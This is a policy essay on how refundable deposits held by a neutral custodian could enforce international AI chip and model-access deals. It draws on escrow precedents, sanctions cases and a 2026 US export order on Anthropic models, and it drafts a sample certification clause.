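Another experiment, *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, let participants pay to punish each other. Punishing only those who broke their promises did not improve compliance, but compliance rose significantly when participants could also punish those who refused to take part.

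An access deal between two states resembles the more successful version of the deposit experiment, because it cannot go ahead unless both join. But the comparison makes the access deposit look more promising than it is. Everyone in the laboratory scheme was asked for a deposit and got the security of the others' deposits in return. If only the supplier pays a deposit, it takes on a risk and gets no security. Laboratory players also spend their own money, usually in small amounts, and don't answer to voters or security advisers.

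Deposits from both sides would bring an AI deal closer to the design that worked. The United States could post a deposit that it would forfeit if its chips were late, and the UAE could post one that it would forfeit if its investments were late. Both would get refunds if either failed to pay. The Emirati deposit would have supported the firmer investment plans that Lutnick was reportedly asking for, but it would still be hard to match the deadlines for chips and investments.

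### Why a supplier may refuse to pay

Hovi and colleagues concluded that deposits could keep states from breaking or leaving a climate agreement but probably could not persuade them to join. States differ too much for an agreement to require all of them to take part, and a threat to cancel the agreement if one stays out may not be believable. They thought deposits would have to be combined with other measures, such as trade restrictions on states that refused. A recipient of AI access has no comparable means of putting pressure on the United States.

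A state's attitude to penalties also depends on whether it expects to pay them. According to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, the states most sceptical of penalties under the Kyoto Protocol did not expect to comply or were unsure whether they could. Supporters seemed to assume that other countries would face the penalties, much as Germany had when it asked for automatic fines in the euro area. Amundsen and colleagues reported that the United States had favoured strong enforcement in climate talks, while China opposed it on principle. In an access deal the United States would be the one at risk, so its position in the climate talks is weak evidence that it would pay a deposit.

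A supplier's refusal is only weak evidence that it plans to delay, because it could have good-faith reasons to refuse. Congress would have to approve the money, and a future president might find a real security problem with the shipment. Even a supplier that intended to deliver might decide that the deal was not worth a one-in-ten risk of losing $400 million by mistake.

The size of the deposit depends largely on how badly each side wants the deal. If the supplier can walk away more easily than the other side, it will probably pay no deposit, or one too small to matter.

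The supplier might also agree to a deposit but promise fewer chips. The article on climate enforcement describes states similarly lowering their targets until nobody expects to have trouble meeting them. A supplier willing to announce 100,000 chips a year without a deposit might promise only 20,000 if it had to make one. The recipient could be better off with the smaller promise, because it could then build data centres and power plants for the chips that were likely to arrive.

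## Who would hold an AI access deposit and who would declare it forfeit

A supplier state could agree to post a large deposit, but on terms that make forfeiture almost impossible. It might insist that a bank it can pressure hold the money, or keep the right to excuse its own delays. The older escrows offer tested models for some of these terms, but not all.

### Three kinds of custodian

The Netherlands' 1981 arrangement with the United States is a good starting point because it protected the bank as well as the money. Under the notes published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, neither country's courts would normally hear claims against De Nederlandsche Bank or its subsidiary over how they managed the Security Account, and neither country would enforce a foreign judgment on such a claim. The subsidiary existed only to run the account, so it had no other business for a government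 to threaten.

An access deposit could copy all of this if the supplier state signed the agreement, as the United States did in 1981. But the wording on immunity would need to be tighter. The banks had immunity from each country's courts "in accordance with their laws", which might let a country narrow the protection by changing its own law.

The Netherlands and its central bank would be less neutral hosts today, because the dispute would be about chips rather than hostages. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed the Dutch government for years over where ASML may sell those machines.

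The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which held Libya's money, is probably the best choice to hold an access deposit. Its 1930 charter protects deposits from seizure and confiscation, and in 2010 Switzerland's highest court refused to let investment funds seize money that Argentina's central bank kept at the BIS. Politics can still affect the BIS, however. The Federal Reserve is a member, and in March 2022 the BIS suspended Russia's central bank after the invasion of Ukraine.

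A commercial depositary is more exposed. One example is Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and other investors. Of the €241 billion on its bank's balance sheet at the end of June 2026, €202 billion related to sanctioned Russian assets, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for obeying the EU's freeze, and in May the court awarded the central bank 18.2 trillion roubles (about €220 billion), or 24 times Euroclear's capital.

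Euroclear lost its appeal in July. It does not recognize the Moscow court's authority, and Landauro reported in *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim* that Euroclear had asked a Belgian court to block enforcement. But Russia could still pursue Euroclear's assets in countries friendlier to Moscow, such as China, Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates, according to Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*. The rating agency Fitch considered the danger remote over the next 12 to 18 months.

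A bank holding an access deposit could face the same kind of conflict if the supplier state ordered it not to pay and a court in the recipient state ordered it to pay. The sum would be far smaller, and Euroclear could survive paying a $4 billion deposit twice because the extra $4 billion is less than half of its capital. But a bank with business in both countries would have good reason to refuse to hold the deposit or to demand a guarantee against losses.

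### What immunity protects against

Governments generally treat the property of foreign central banks as immune from seizure by creditors. The American statute protects property that a foreign central bank holds "for its own account", as quoted in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*. An escrow might not qualify, because the central bank would be holding the money for someone else. The agreement should therefore grant immunity expressly, as the Dutch notes did.

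*Peterson* also shows that foreign intermediaries offer little protection. Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, owned about $1.75 billion in bonds in a Citibank account in New York. A Luxembourg company, Clearstream, controlled the account, and in 2008 Bank Markazi put an Italian bank between itself and Clearstream. Bank Markazi and Clearstream argued that the assets were really in Luxembourg. In 2012 Congress passed a statute that identified the terrorism victims' lawsuit by its docket number and overrode any other law that would have kept the victims from collecting the assets. The Supreme Court later upheld the statute.

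If the BIS invested an access deposit in American government bonds held in New York, Congress could reach the money in much the same way when the United States was about to forfeit the deposit. This is a good reason to copy the 1981 ban on investing the money in either party's country. Keeping the deposit in euros or Swiss francs would also reduce the need for payments through New York, but the United States would still have leverage over a custodian that needs dollars for its other business.

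Iran challenged the American measures at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) under a 1955 treaty of friendship that protected each country's "companies". In *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023), the court held by ten votes to five that it had no jurisdiction over the claims about Bank Markazi, because the bank bought bonds as part of its work as a central bank and so did not count as a company. Iran won on claims about Iranian companies, for which the United States owed compensation.

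Sochacka (2024), in *Shaping the Immunity of Central Banks*, concluded that when a court finds it has no jurisdiction over a freeze, the result in practice favours the state that imposed it. A treaty on an access deposit could avoid this by naming the account and the court that would hear disputes. It should also remain binding until the custodian pays out the money, because a supplier might otherwise withdraw from it, as the United States withdrew from the 1955 treaty in 2018. The treaty would protect the money best if the account were outside the United States, because American courts, as the ICJ noted, apply a newer federal statute over an older treaty, even one still in force.

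The Russian assets show another limit, since the EU has not confiscated the principal more than four years after the invasion. In late 2025 it considered using the money to support Ukraine, but Belgium feared that it would bear most of the risk, and the EU settled on an ordinary €90 billion loan (The Brussels Times, *EU*, 2026). In November 2026 Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that no amount of capital would let the company withstand a confiscation or forced transfer, and said its shareholders, which include the Belgian state, would have to help first (Kommersant, *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы*, 2026). *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reports that EU leaders failed to agree on another loan for Ukraine later that month, and that the use of the assets was still in dispute.

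But Russia still cannot use its money. The freeze originally depended on all EU governments renewing it every six months. In December 2025 the EU added a separate ban on transfers that would keep the assets in place even if the sanctions lapsed, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The regulation in EUR-Lex describes this ban as temporary. Euroclear earned €2.3 billion in interest on the assets in the first half of 2026 and set aside €1.5 billion of it for the EU. A supplier state that wanted to avoid losing an access deposit could stop the recipient from being paid by freezing the deposit, without confiscating it.

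The deposit would also need protection from creditors outside the deal. Under the Algiers Accords, Iran can ask the courts of any country to enforce an award against the United States. If Iran won a large award over its undelivered weapons, it might try to collect from American money held in Basel or Amsterdam, and only the host country's law could reliably stop it.

### Turning access into a plain event

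Algeria could see whether 52 people had left Iran, and the IAEA could weigh uranium. Access has no equivalent moment. A shipment of chips may have an export licence and still be in a warehouse, or be in a data centre that has no power. A model may be available but too slow to be useful. The two states could make access easier to certify by agreeing on a test. For a model used over the internet, the clause might read as follows:

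1. From 1 March 2028 to 28 February 2029, the Supplier shall ensure that the Recipient can use the model named in Annex A, or a later model from the same developer that scores at least as high, at a rate of at least 10 million words an hour.
2. Each day the Recipient shall give the model 200 tasks, drawn at random from a sealed pool, at the rate in paragraph 1. The day is a day of access if the model achieves at least 90 percent of the reference score in Annex A.
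3. The Certifier shall receive every result and may repeat any test. A day also counts as a day of access if the Recipient's own equipment caused the failure or the Recipient obstructed the Certifier.
4. By the fifth day of each month, the Certifier shall tell the Custodian how many days of the previous month were without access. Except under paragraph 3, it shall not consider the reason.
5. Within three working days, the Custodian shall release $12 million from the deposit for each day without access.

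The daily sum adds up to $360 million over a 30-day month, slightly more than the break-even figure in the previous section's middle example. A full year without access would cost the supplier about $4.4 billion.

The recipient runs the test because it needs to use the model. The test scores the model's performance as well as checking the connection, since a supplier could formally deliver the named model while running a weaker version. The certifier would write the tasks and keep them secret so the developer could not train the model on them.

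A random test will sometimes fail an honest supplier. Suppose the model normally gets 80 percent of the tasks right and so needs 144 correct answers out of 200 to pass. It would fall short by chance on about one day in 400, so the supplier would be wrongly charged for roughly one day a year. A second test on the same day would catch nearly all such errors.

For chips, the clause could name the type, number and site, and the test could be a standard computing job. If 20,000 chips would finish the job in six hours, 15,000 would need about eight, and the supplier would fail the test. A charge proportional to the shortfall, here $3 million a day, would be better. Otherwise a supplier that could not send the last 5,000 chips would have no financial reason to send the first 15,000. The certifier would also have to check that the site had power and cooling, because a recipient with an unfinished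 data centre loses nothing when its chips are late.

This part of the design borrows most from the interim nuclear deal. But the IAEA had decades of practice and established methods, and no inspectorate of similar standing exists for AI.

### The June 2026 order as a test case

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and withdrew both models from everyone, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again on 1 July.

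A letter of this kind takes effect immediately, without public comment. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Lawfare described this order as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to a model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

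The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay also gives reason to doubt that a company "exports" a model by answering a foreign user's question, since the user never receives the model itself.

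If the sample clause had covered a recipient state's access to Mythos 5, the certifier would have reported 18 days without access, and the United States would have lost $216 million. The certifier would not have had to decide whether the order was justified, or even lawful. The American government would probably ask for a security exception, and the table shows how much each of three possible versions would have saved it.

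| Treatment of security suspensions | Days charged | Sum forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Every day counts | 18 | $216 million |
| Ten free days a year | 8 | $96 million |
| Days are free while the supplier's own users also lack access | 4 | $48 million |
| All security suspensions are free | 0 | Nothing |

The last version would make the deposit nearly worthless, because the supplier could avoid any loss by calling a delay a security measure. Judges could review such claims, and they do not always defer. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, the ICJ rejected the United States' argument that freezing Iranian property was necessary to protect its essential security interests, because the United States had not convincingly demonstrated the necessity. But the treaty in that case exempted only measures that were in fact necessary. Newer American investment treaties exempt measures that a state itself "considers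 necessary", which leaves judges much less to review. The ICJ also took almost seven years to rule after Iran filed the case.

Excusing the supplier from forfeiture while its own users also lack access is a better test of motive. A government that wants an advantage over the recipient has little reason to deprive American companies of the same model, though it could keep using the model in secret. The figure of four days assumes that the exception would have ended on 26 June, when, according to Stratfor, Anthropic said the department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organizations.

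A few free days a year would be simpler to administer. They would give officials time to investigate a sudden danger, but a supplier might start treating them as an allowance to use up.

The clause also covers delays that involve no formal order. The government had pressed OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models at first only to government-vetted organizations, and OpenAI confirmed on the day of the Mythos clearance that it would do so. The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's unpublished framework for new models was voluntary in name only. If the supplier forfeited money only after a formal suspension, officials could avoid the penalty by asking a company to wait.

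A charge of $12 million a day for security suspensions is small compared with any danger serious enough to justify withdrawing a model worldwide. This weakens the best objection to the charge, which is that nobody should have to think about money in an emergency. The charge might also be useful because it would give the Treasury a reason to ask why another department had acted without consulting anyone.

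### A certificate first, a tribunal afterwards

The Security Account separated the difficult legal decision from the simple act of payment. The same division would work well for an AI access deposit, but the legal decision would need to be faster.

Commercial banks already offer a faster arrangement, the demand guarantee. The bank pays when it receives a specified document, and the parties argue afterwards about whether the money was due. The sample clause works the same way. Its main danger is that a certifier's mistake could cost the supplier hundreds of millions of dollars, which the payee might be slow to return.

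One solution is for the certificate to trigger a transfer of the money to a second account, beyond the supplier's control, before anyone receives it. Either state would have 30 days to object, and three arbitrators would have another 90 days to rule. If the arbitrators missed that deadline, the custodian would pay. The Algiers Accords used a similar sequence for disputed bank debts but set no deadline for moving the money without a ruling, so a party could still gain by prolonging the case.

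The agreement must also settle what happens if the certifier issues no certificate. Without Algeria's certificate, the money in London would have gone back to the United States. A similar rule for an access deposit would reward a supplier for keeping the certifier from working, for example by refusing to agree on a replacement when one resigned. The opposite rule, under which the supplier loses the money unless someone certifies access, would tempt the recipient to keep inspectors out. Paragraph 3 of the sample clause covers obstruction by the recipient. To deal with obstruction by the supplier, the agreement could let the head of the BIS or another outsider appoint a certifier if the two states had not done so within 14 days.

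Certifiers may need protection. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court because of their rulings. An engineer who might have to certify that the United States was late could fear similar treatment. The supplier state should promise not to penalize the certifier, which should preferably be an organization that does little American business.

### Who should receive the money

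The recipient state is the obvious payee because it suffers from the delay, but a deposit large enough to deter the supplier may pay the recipient more than the delay costs it. In the previous section's example, a month's delay cost the recipient $100 million. Under the sample clause, the custodian would release $360 million for that month. If all of that went to the recipient, it would be $260 million better off than if access had come on time.

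The recipient could then provoke a delay in several ways. It could be slow to issue visas to the supplier's engineers, or interfere with its own connection and blame the model. Most worryingly, it could relax its safeguards, let a company from a rival country near the chips and wait for the supplier to suspend access. If the clause charged the supplier for security suspensions, the recipient would profit from creating the security problem.

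The remedy is to pay the recipient slightly less than it loses from a delay. If it received $3 million of the daily $12 million, a month's delay would bring it $90 million and cost it $100 million, so it would still prefer access. The other $9 million a day would go to a party that could not cause a delay, such as an international relief fund, as the EU's fines go to the euro countries' rescue fund.

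Splitting the money, however, could make a bribe worthwhile for both the supplier and the recipient. For that month, the supplier would lose $360 million, of which the recipient would get only $90 million. The supplier could offer the recipient $150 million to report that the tests had gone well. Both would gain, and the relief fund would lose $270 million. If delay was worth $200 million a month to the supplier, it would pay the bribe again, since $150 million is less than it would gain from the delay.

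The certifier's right to repeat tests would make such a bargain harder to hide. The two governments could still change the agreement openly, as states usually can. Giving the fund a right to object to any waiver would make this less attractive, but both governments would have to want that restriction when they signed. A recipient might reasonably prefer the freedom to settle, particularly if it expected to need the supplier's goodwill for the next shipment.

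### Could a president post the deposit alone?

The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, and makes deliberate violations a crime. A president could promise a deposit in an agreement with another state, but generally could not fund it without Congress.

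The Judgment Fund, which paid Iran's interest in 2016, might cover a claim after the United States broke an access deal. It would not solve this problem, because a deposit has to be in place before there is any claim to settle.

A president might also try to fund the deposit from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury uses to trade currencies and lend to other governments. In 1995 the Clinton administration drew on it to help Mexico after Congress failed to approve a rescue. But the fund's legal purpose is to support orderly exchange rates, which has little to do with guaranteeing a delivery of chips. The Treasury might describe the deposit as an ordinary holding of foreign currency, but that would be hard to defend once the custodian had paid the money to someone else. A later administration could argue that the deposit had been unlawful from the start and demand the money back.

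The government could avoid using public money by asking Nvidia or Anthropic to post the deposit. The companies could do this voluntarily, but a law against charging fees for export licence applications might complicate requiring it. As with the diverted chip payments discussed earlier, the loss would fall on a company that doesn't control the licences. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic would have lost its deposit because of an order that it had 90 minutes to obey.

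A specific act of Congress would therefore be much safer for the recipient. It could appropriate the full sum without an expiry date, authorize the custodian to pay on the certifier's statement, and exempt that payment from American sanctions. A later Congress could repeal the exemption, but it could not recover money already in Basel by repealing the appropriation.

Congress might take months to act, or refuse, so the recipient should not start building data centres on a president's signature alone. The recipient could borrow a safeguard from the 1981 hostage agreement by making its own investments due only after the custodian confirmed that the supplier's deposit had arrived.
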